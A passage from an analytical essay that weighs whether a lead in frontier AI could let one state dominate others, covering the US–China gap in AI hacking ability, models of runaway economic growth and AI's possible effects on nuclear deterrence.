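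Other governments reacted with warnings and requests for information. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI in their defence. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that by June financial regulators wanted to know more about frontier AI. They were preparing for a danger to banks and companies, and had no reason to think that Anthropic would threaten anyone.

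The first rival to come close was another American company, OpenAI. Its GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI therefore lasted less than a month, although Anthropic had its model in-house for longer.

China took longer. In June Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which AISI found about as good as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the seven-month-old Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

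In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which according to El Financiero practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. AISI and CAISI tested it together and found that it fell short, at least in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes one test, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels. Around the beginning of December, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match Mythos Preview, according to its article *China's AI runs on American chips*. By then the American lead in hacking had lasted nearly eight months.

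AISI's four to seven months and these eight months measure the gap in different directions. AISI counted back from GLM-5.2 to the last American models of similar ability, which were older than Mythos Preview. The eight months run forward from Mythos Preview to the first Chinese model that matched it, and are longer because American ability jumped suddenly between those older models and Mythos Preview. A state that fears a decisive lead should care more about the forward interval, since that is how long the leader has to act.

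Anthropic's lead gave defenders time to repair software. Anthropic neither sought nor won a concession from any government, so the episode is poor evidence of what a hostile state could do with the same lead. But it is better evidence of how short a lead can be, because OpenAI caught up within weeks despite secrecy and limited access.

An attacker whose models are seven months behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. How much damage such an attacker can do depends on the absolute capability of its models and on how quickly its targets update their software.

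### What it means to lead

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if democracies slow down for caution by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to allow more time for caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

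Qian thinks that fear of China no longer matches the measurements. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Chinese researchers aren't leaving America in large numbers either. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. These are good reasons to doubt that China will soon overtake the United States, but they don't establish how large a lead would be safe or decisive.

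ChinaTalk challenges Amodei's arithmetic, because an American slowdown would also give Chinese companies fewer new American models to learn from. If copying gives them six months of progress and American companies delay every release by six months, Chinese companies lose about as much as American ones, so the gap between released models may hardly change. The argument works best for delayed releases, because American companies would go on improving their models in private. ChinaTalk admits that limits on research itself would reduce the American lead.

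Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are following different paths and that neither can achieve true dominance in AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote earlier with Mitre, divides the competition into five races, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. The races include building the best AI, bringing it into the armed forces and intelligence services, spreading it through the economy and getting other countries to adopt one's own technology.

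The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, also doubts that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States needs more electricity, a stronger manufacturing base and companies that know how to use AI. Otherwise China may do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Chinese models are cheap, and some American companies now depend on them. El Financiero reports that Airbnb and DoorDash run them on local servers, and the start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. China also gains little power over an American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model.

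Kahl and Wang's argument is persuasive if AI improves gradually, because a country then has years to put each advance to use. It is weaker if there is an intelligence explosion, because a rival's better factories and wider adoption might take effect too late.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, considers that harder case by assuming that AGI is imminent or already here. It divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, as they are now; one is close to it; only one has it; and both have it. At the present gap, the phase in which only the United States had AGI would last about seven months. It could be longer if AGI sped up American research, or shorter if China stole the model.

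According to CNAS, having AGI would not by itself make either state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to. CNAS considers effects on the economy, the information people receive, military power and domestic politics. It also considers a loss of control over the AI, which could leave the first state to build AGI worse off than its rival. The phases might also be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. The leader might then not know that it had a period as the only state with AGI to exploit, and its rival might not know that it had reason to panic.

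CNAS advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. This advice makes sense only if the United States would still be free to act after China had succeeded. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would try to prevent that, so CNAS evidently expects the third phase to fall short of domination, at least at first.

### Everyone else

The gap between these two countries and all others is wider than the gap between them. By Segal's figures, the rest of the world had about 10% of GPU cluster performance in May 2025. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe 3. In the 2026 AI Index, the totals are 50 for the United States and 30 for China, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The index also puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, a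 sum few governments could match.

Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers. They hope to become strong in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, and to gain more from using AI than they lose by not inventing it. A few countries already have something the leaders need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. This gives the Dutch and Taiwanese governments some bargaining power, but neither could quickly use it to produce a frontier model.

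Open-weight models narrow part of the gap. Any government with enough chips to run it can download a Chinese model and be four to seven months behind the frontier without training anything. An American company could cut a weaker state off from a closed model during a dispute, but nobody can take back a model that the state has already downloaded. The state would still depend on foreign developers for the next model, which they may not release for download. Alibaba, for example, offered its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own servers.

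In Segal's worst case for the middle powers, frontier AI continues to need enormous amounts of capital, energy and computing power and also begins to improve itself, so they never catch up. Many of these countries are already far behind in AI and much weaker militarily than the United States, yet they govern themselves. They rely for protection on allies, on trade that both sides value and, in a few cases, on nuclear weapons. To dominate them, a leader in superintelligence would need to overcome those protections, not just lengthen its lead.

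## Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

A country might dominate the others without fighting them if its economy grew so much faster that theirs became negligible by comparison. The closest precedent is nineteenth-century Britain, which industrialised first and led the world in manufacturing for several decades.

### Britain's industrial lead

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives each country's share of world manufacturing, in per cent.

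| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

In 1860 Britain and China produced about the same amount, but Britain produced far more per head. On the index in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which sets Britain's output per head in 1900 at 100, Britain stood at 64 in 1860 and China at 4.

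Total output was a poor predictor of who would win a war. Britain attacked China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British traders' opium, and its steamships and guns outclassed China's weapons. The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, an indemnity and access to five ports. In a second war, Britain and France took Beijing in 1860 and won further concessions. With an industrial lead of 16 to 1 per head, Britain coerced China repeatedly, but it wanted trade and did not govern the country, which the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912.

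Britain began conquering India before it had an industrial lead. When the East India Company won the battle that gave it Bengal in 1757, Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactures. The Company fought largely with Indian soldiers, much as Cortés fought with Tlaxcalans. Industry mattered more later. India's industrial output per head fell from 7 on the index in 1750 to 2 in 1913. Historians disagree about how much colonial tariffs and cheap machine-made cloth each contributed to the fall.

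Britain gained much less against other European powers. It beat Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56 with France and the Ottoman Empire as allies, and it stood aside while Prussia united Germany.

Britain also tried to keep its technology at home. It barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and reproduced its spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and in manufacturing per head by 1913. Germany passed Britain only in total manufacturing. In a separate series from Fordham University, Germany had 17.7% of world industrial production in 1913 and Britain had 14.0%. German output per head was still about a quarter lower, but Germany had many more people.

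British industrial output per head rose by 80% between 1860 and 1913, yet Britain's lead over the United States disappeared. This is good evidence that a nation's power over its rivals depends on how far ahead of them it is.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks a rising power's success depends more on how quickly it spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through its whole economy than on invention in new industries. Scholars usually credit such invention, as in chemicals, where Germany was ahead around 1900. In his account, the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another.

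The figures per head fit Ding's theory, since the United States passed Britain by 1913 and Germany did not. But the United States also had cheap land, coal and iron on a scale that Britain and Germany lacked, which would have helped it under almost any theory. If Ding is right, the inventor of superintelligence could lose its lead to a country that uses AI more widely. But his mechanism depends on training engineers, which is slow. A superintelligence might do the engineers' work itself, and then the supply of chips and machinery would limit how quickly a country could put AI to use.

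### Growth that accelerates with size

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could make an economic lead grow instead of shrink. In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, so the ratio between two economies that grow at the same rate stays constant. Once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects the growth rate to rise continuously as a result. He illustrates this with the formula

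Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t),

where Y0 is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. At every moment the growth rate is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster.

Suppose two isolated economies have starting sizes of 1.5 and 1, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the smaller one initially grows at 3% a year, the larger one starts at 4.5%. The larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller one after 20 years and 51 times its size after 22. Shortly afterwards, the larger economy's growth curve becomes vertical, like the one Ord describes for AI.

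Absolute size matters in this formula, because the ratio between the two economies widens at a rate proportional to the difference in their output. If both economies were ten times as large, the same lead of 1.5 to 1 would at first widen ten times as fast.

An economy could also outgrow the rest by keeping a constant lead in time. Forethought calculates that an economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3% a year. If both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

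This scenario depends on growth becoming that fast. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but he admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. In an earlier report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Growth of 30% a year has no precedent, research has diminishing returns, and a few tasks that AI couldn't do might hold back growth.

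### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded among themselves and had the same AI, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others and not fall behind.

He thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States just over 70% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

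Britain's rise is a weak precedent because it started from almost nothing. Its share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold in 130 years and still fell short of a quarter. To go from a quarter to 70%, the United States would have to grow eight times as much as all other countries together, including those that use its AI. Davidson's alternative is more plausible. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could form a bloc and outgrow the rest, though no single country would then have outgrown the others.

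No country can make everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rebuild the parts of the chip industry that other countries run. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. He thinks a country with more than half of world output might accept that, since an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms. Davidson is assuming that very fast growth has already begun. A government that cut off trade too early would cause a long depression and have to justify it to voters.

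### Copying by followers

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technologies.

American companies would also have strong reasons to help foreign ones. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build better robots. The robots would be in Germany, and the German government could tax the profits. For the United States to outgrow Germany, its government would have to ban deals that make American companies richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian states, as export controls on chips are already partly meant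 to do.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong edition of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He repeated his 2019 argument that people would not speed up along with the research, so engineers who took apart the leader's latest robot would finish long after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as invention because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo answered that the followers' AI would be months out of date. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson conceded that Germany, using Chinese AI, might well be too slow.

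Davidson and Kokotajlo continued to disagree about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson expects progress in AI software to level off, after which Germany would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. If physical industry then took years to transform, Germany could still catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would by then own more than half of the world's useful physical capital. Davidson doubted that such capital would double in less than three months so soon, and had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI.

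The exchange also revealed two limits to outgrowing the world by commerce alone. Kokotajlo suggested that even Israel could do it with a six-month lead, but he dropped a version of the example in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the United States would catch up quickly. He also accepted that the leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to keep the rest of the world from catching up.

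Companies with a monopoly could slow the leader down too. Davidson's example is ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits from any chip-printing machine an AI helped it improve, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy the company, bribe its staff or steal its data.

Fear of setting a precedent might also stop a bloc from forming. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson finds this objection interesting but weak, because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

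### Space and the speed of industry

An economic lead would end if technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could take 90% of the energy in the solar system and keep that share after losing its technological lead. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly all of it, which would depend on how much the first to arrive can claim and whether the others let it. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

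Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to expand its physical economy to outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion, and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If it doubled its capital once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson considers this route unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He now thinks faster doubling is more likely than he did at first, because the company would begin with AI well beyond AGI.

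### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's formula does not include copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a lead that copying shrinks and other forces widen. An economy has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace people in any job. It tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is (the technology gap, x), how widely they use it (the deployment gap, z), and how much equipment they have to run it (the hardware gap, h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. If investment responds quickly to productivity and hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per head is x + z.

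Once the leader's initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = (λx × x) + (β × z)

change in z = (ρ × x) + (λz × z).

The rates λx and λz are negative if leads fade as followers copy and catch up. β measures learning from use, since a bloc that uses AI more widely gathers more experience for improving it. ρ measures the extent to which better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI speeds up its own improvement.

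Even without an explosion, the gaps grow if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Better AI leads to wider use, which in turn leads to better AI. If this loop adds more to the leading economy's advantage than copying by others removes, the advantage grows.

If β and ρ are 0.2, λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2, the feedbacks multiply to 0.04 and the decay rates to 0.03, so the lead grows. But the logarithm of the income ratio grows by only about 2.7% a year, and takes about 26 years to double. A leader 1.5 times as rich as the follower would be 2.25 times as rich after 26 years, and would need about 90 years to become 100 times as rich. If both feedbacks were 0.17 instead, the lead would shrink, but the logarithm would take more than two centuries to halve. Over any period that a government plans for, the two cases look almost the same. With much stronger feedback, where β and ρ are 0.9 and both decay rates are −0.2,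 the logarithm doubles every year for as long as hardware keeps up.

When hardware runs short, a bloc can use only as much AI as it has the equipment to run. This slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead, because the leader's higher income pays for more hardware. If μ measures how strongly the income gap widens the hardware gap, and λh how quickly a hardware lead fades, the lead grows without an explosion when

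β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, this requires β above 0.45. Sytsma also compares economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity with those where it responds slowly. Slow investment mostly delays the growth of the income gap.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. The table gives the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

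| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, income gap below 100 to 1 | Income gap reaches 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because fading depends on the feedbacks, not the size of the initial lead. The technology feedback λx was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware and two through learning from use. Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

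Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A policy of "full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and data-centre construction. In its strong form, it prevented 11.5% of the hundredfold gaps with an explosion and 92.8% of those without one. A milder policy, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented 0.8% of the gaps with an explosion and 19.3% of those without one at full strength.

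Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the results support this only in part. Without an explosion, strengthening denial from weak to strong at the same fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked about as well whether it began early or somewhat later. These percentages come from only about 80 runs. The policy also requires a country with a fifth of the leader's income to be able to deprive the leader of chips. Today the leader, the United States, restricts its main rival's access to chips. A follower could restrict the leader's access only if it controlled something the leader could not do without.

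### Why the shares are not probabilities

The shares in the table depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't show that superintelligence has about an even chance of producing a hundredfold gap. Each run drew λx from the range −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so 62.5% of draws should be positive. In this model a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so the chosen range itself makes most runs diverge.

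One can undo this choice with some arithmetic. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82 (about 5%) reached it and more than half converged. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10% chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely one assumes an intelligence explosion to be, which is an input to the model.

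The upper limit of 0.50 is doubtful. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains an advantage over the follower. The leader's technology then grows faster than the follower's by about 0.5 a year in logarithmic terms. Sytsma uses this number for λx, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, x. The two agree only when x is 1, where the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. At larger gaps, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies.

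In 16% to 38% of runs, the lead grows without reaching a hundredfold gap. Sytsma counts these runs as cases of decisive economic advantage, but after 20 years the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich per head as the follower, a smaller gap than the present one between the United States and Britain.

The model also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years and sets no ceiling on technology. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the lead would grow large but eventually stop growing. The model leaves out alliances, other countries and loss of control over AI. Its conditions are its most useful part because they identify what to measure: how much AI improves through use, how quickly better AI spreads, and how much of the resulting income goes into hardware.

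A decisive economic advantage would still not be domination, and Sytsma does not claim that it would let the leader compel others by force. Income per head in Luxembourg is more than a hundred times that in Burundi, but Luxembourg does not dominate other countries. The total size of an economy matters more, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, even though its economy is about twelve times as large at market exchange rates. A hundredfold gap between two large blocs would be new, however. A leader with the same population as its rival would spend ten times the rival's entire output on AI hardware every year if it invested 10% of its income, the highest rate Sytsma considers. It could afford weapons and defences on a similar scale.

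## Nuclear deterrence against a state with superintelligence

A country a hundred times as rich as its rival could still lose its largest cities to the rival's nuclear weapons. North Korea is the best example of how much such weapons protect a weak state. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think the value of a lead in AI depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Even a very large lead has limits if deterrence holds, but without it the leader could coerce its rivals as no state can today.

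The political scientist James Fearon expects deterrence to survive. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he explains that a state's safety from invasion used to depend on its forces and economy relative to its enemy's. Nuclear weapons changed this because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and he doubts any of it would help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power.

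He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. By this reasoning, a state far behind in AI could refuse domination on the matters it cares about most, if enough of its weapons would survive an attack.

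### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack meant to destroy them. When two states both have it, neither can start a nuclear war without suffering terrible damage, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, an attacker could escape this condition by destroying all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), by disabling the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or by shooting down the missiles the rival fires back.

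The United States divides its long-range nuclear weapons between missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China have all of these and also carry missiles on large trucks. The United States has avoided doing so because Americans would object to nuclear weapons on their roads. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each until it expired in February 2026. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that China had about 350 deliverable warheads that year and was on course for 700 within a few years. They cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

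### Silos and the arithmetic of survival

Lieber and Press are the best-known critics of the view that these forces are safe. Their article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argues that better technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

Their clearest evidence concerns silos, whose positions are known. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If warheads succeed or fail independently, reducing a silo's chance of survival to 1% would have taken 49 warheads in 1985 and two in 2017.

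A 1% chance sounds negligible, but an attacker has to destroy every weapon. If each of n warheads independently has a chance s of surviving, the chance that none survives is

(1 − s)^n.

| Chance that each warhead survives | None of 50 survives | None of 200 survives | None of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
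| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If each of 200 warheads has a 1% chance of surviving an attack, an average of two survive, and the attacker has a 13% chance of destroying them all. With 1,000 warheads, an average of ten survive, and destroying them all is almost impossible. For a 95% chance of destroying all 1,000, the attacker must reduce each warhead's chance of survival to about one in 20,000.

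A state can also avoid losing its silo-based missiles by firing them as soon as its satellites and radars detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. This policy, called launch on warning, makes accurate warheads less useful to the attacker, but it means a false alarm could start a war.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, seawater blocks radar, and ocean noise masks the little sound they make. AI might help detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a large fleet of satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines and underwater drones that then follow the submarines. Such a system would be enormously expensive today, but Pimpale expects AI to make it much cheaper.

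A state whose submarines were being hunted would take countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, decoys that play recordings of submarines, and patrols close to home, where Russia and China can protect their vessels. Submarines are also getting quieter, while shipping is making the oceans noisier. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow.

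Truck-mounted launchers are easier to see, and AI is already good at tasks like recognising them in satellite images. The attacker usually can't track a truck until the warhead lands, so it has to bombard the whole area the truck could have reached. A launcher travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km of its position half an hour earlier, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cuts the delay to ten minutes, the area shrinks to a ninth, but doubling the truck's speed quadruples it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that many countermeasures are simple. A state can also hide launchers in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build dummy trucks, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

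Lieber and Press nonetheless think hiding is becoming harder. They point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine deployed. Soviet submarines were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. That is a serious gap in a general theory, but it matters less if the leader is the United States and the submarines are Chinese. Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear states to keep their forces safe and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

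The Soviet case also shows a flaw in the table, which assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently. Soviet submarines were vulnerable for shared reasons. Warheads on the same submarine are also lost together, and Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200. Suppose a state keeps 1,000 warheads on five submarines, each with a 1% chance of surviving. An average of ten warheads still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from less than 0.01% to 0.99^5, or about 95%.

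A discovery that exposes every submarine at once would be worse still for the defender. If such a discovery has a 30% chance of working, the defender has a 30% chance of losing the whole fleet, whether it has five submarines or fifty. Having different kinds of weapon protects the defender better than having more submarines. If submarines, trucks and silos each had an independent 30% chance of exposure, the chance of losing all three would be under 3%. A single AI that made several discoveries in the same month would undo some of that protection.

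A single error can also ruin an attack if it affects many targets. If the AI misread one type of decoy everywhere, many launchers would survive. In the example with five submarines, the attacker fails only 5% of the time, but a failure leaves at least one submarine with 200 warheads.

### Missile defence

An attacker that can shoot down missiles doesn't need a perfect first strike. If the strike destroys 99% of 1,000 warheads and the defences stop 90% of the rest, an average of one gets through, and the chance that none does is 37%. Without the first strike, even defences that stopped 99% would let ten through.

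Stopping a nuclear missile attack is very hard because, as Lalwani describes it, the defender must track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them all in under 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths better, distinguish warheads from decoys and help design lighter interceptors. But the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, and it has a strong incentive to hide or falsify the test data an AI would use to learn to recognise the decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a system discussed in the United States that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

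Pimpale thinks an AI lead could reverse these economics. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win. But that would be a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

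Even a tenfold cost reduction is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence, the financial accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most production costs, which include engineering work and specialised parts. A device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Larger savings are therefore possible, but far from assured.

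Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that states fail to keep out smuggled drugs and might also fail to keep out a smuggled bomb. He admits that an AI might detect such attempts too, but it would have to detect all of them.

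### Command systems

A state can't retaliate with its surviving missiles if no order reaches them. West Point's Modern War Institute considers it possible that superintelligence will produce a "wonder weapon" able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Progress in AI is most directly relevant to this part of deterrence, because an attack on software needs no fleet of satellites or interceptors. Outsiders also know least about this part, since governments keep both the weaknesses and the defences secret.

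The American command system includes more than 150 separate systems, such as satellites, radars, airborne command posts and communications links. States disconnect important parts of such systems from outside networks and use different software and radio frequencies, so that one failure doesn't disable everything. Fearon expects them to go further if AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous, for example by combining encryption with printed code tables. Some command bunkers are around 700 metres underground, and even an AI that knew exactly where they were would have no weapon that could destroy them.

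Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to respond with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if the leadership appeared to be dead.

A cyberattack could still delay retaliation by confusing an early-warning system or holding up orders for an hour while other weapons destroyed the silos and launchers. But the attacker would probably need access to the rival's networks beforehand, and discovery could trigger the war it hoped to win with few losses. It also couldn't test the malware on the real target. The disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

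### The defender's time to adapt

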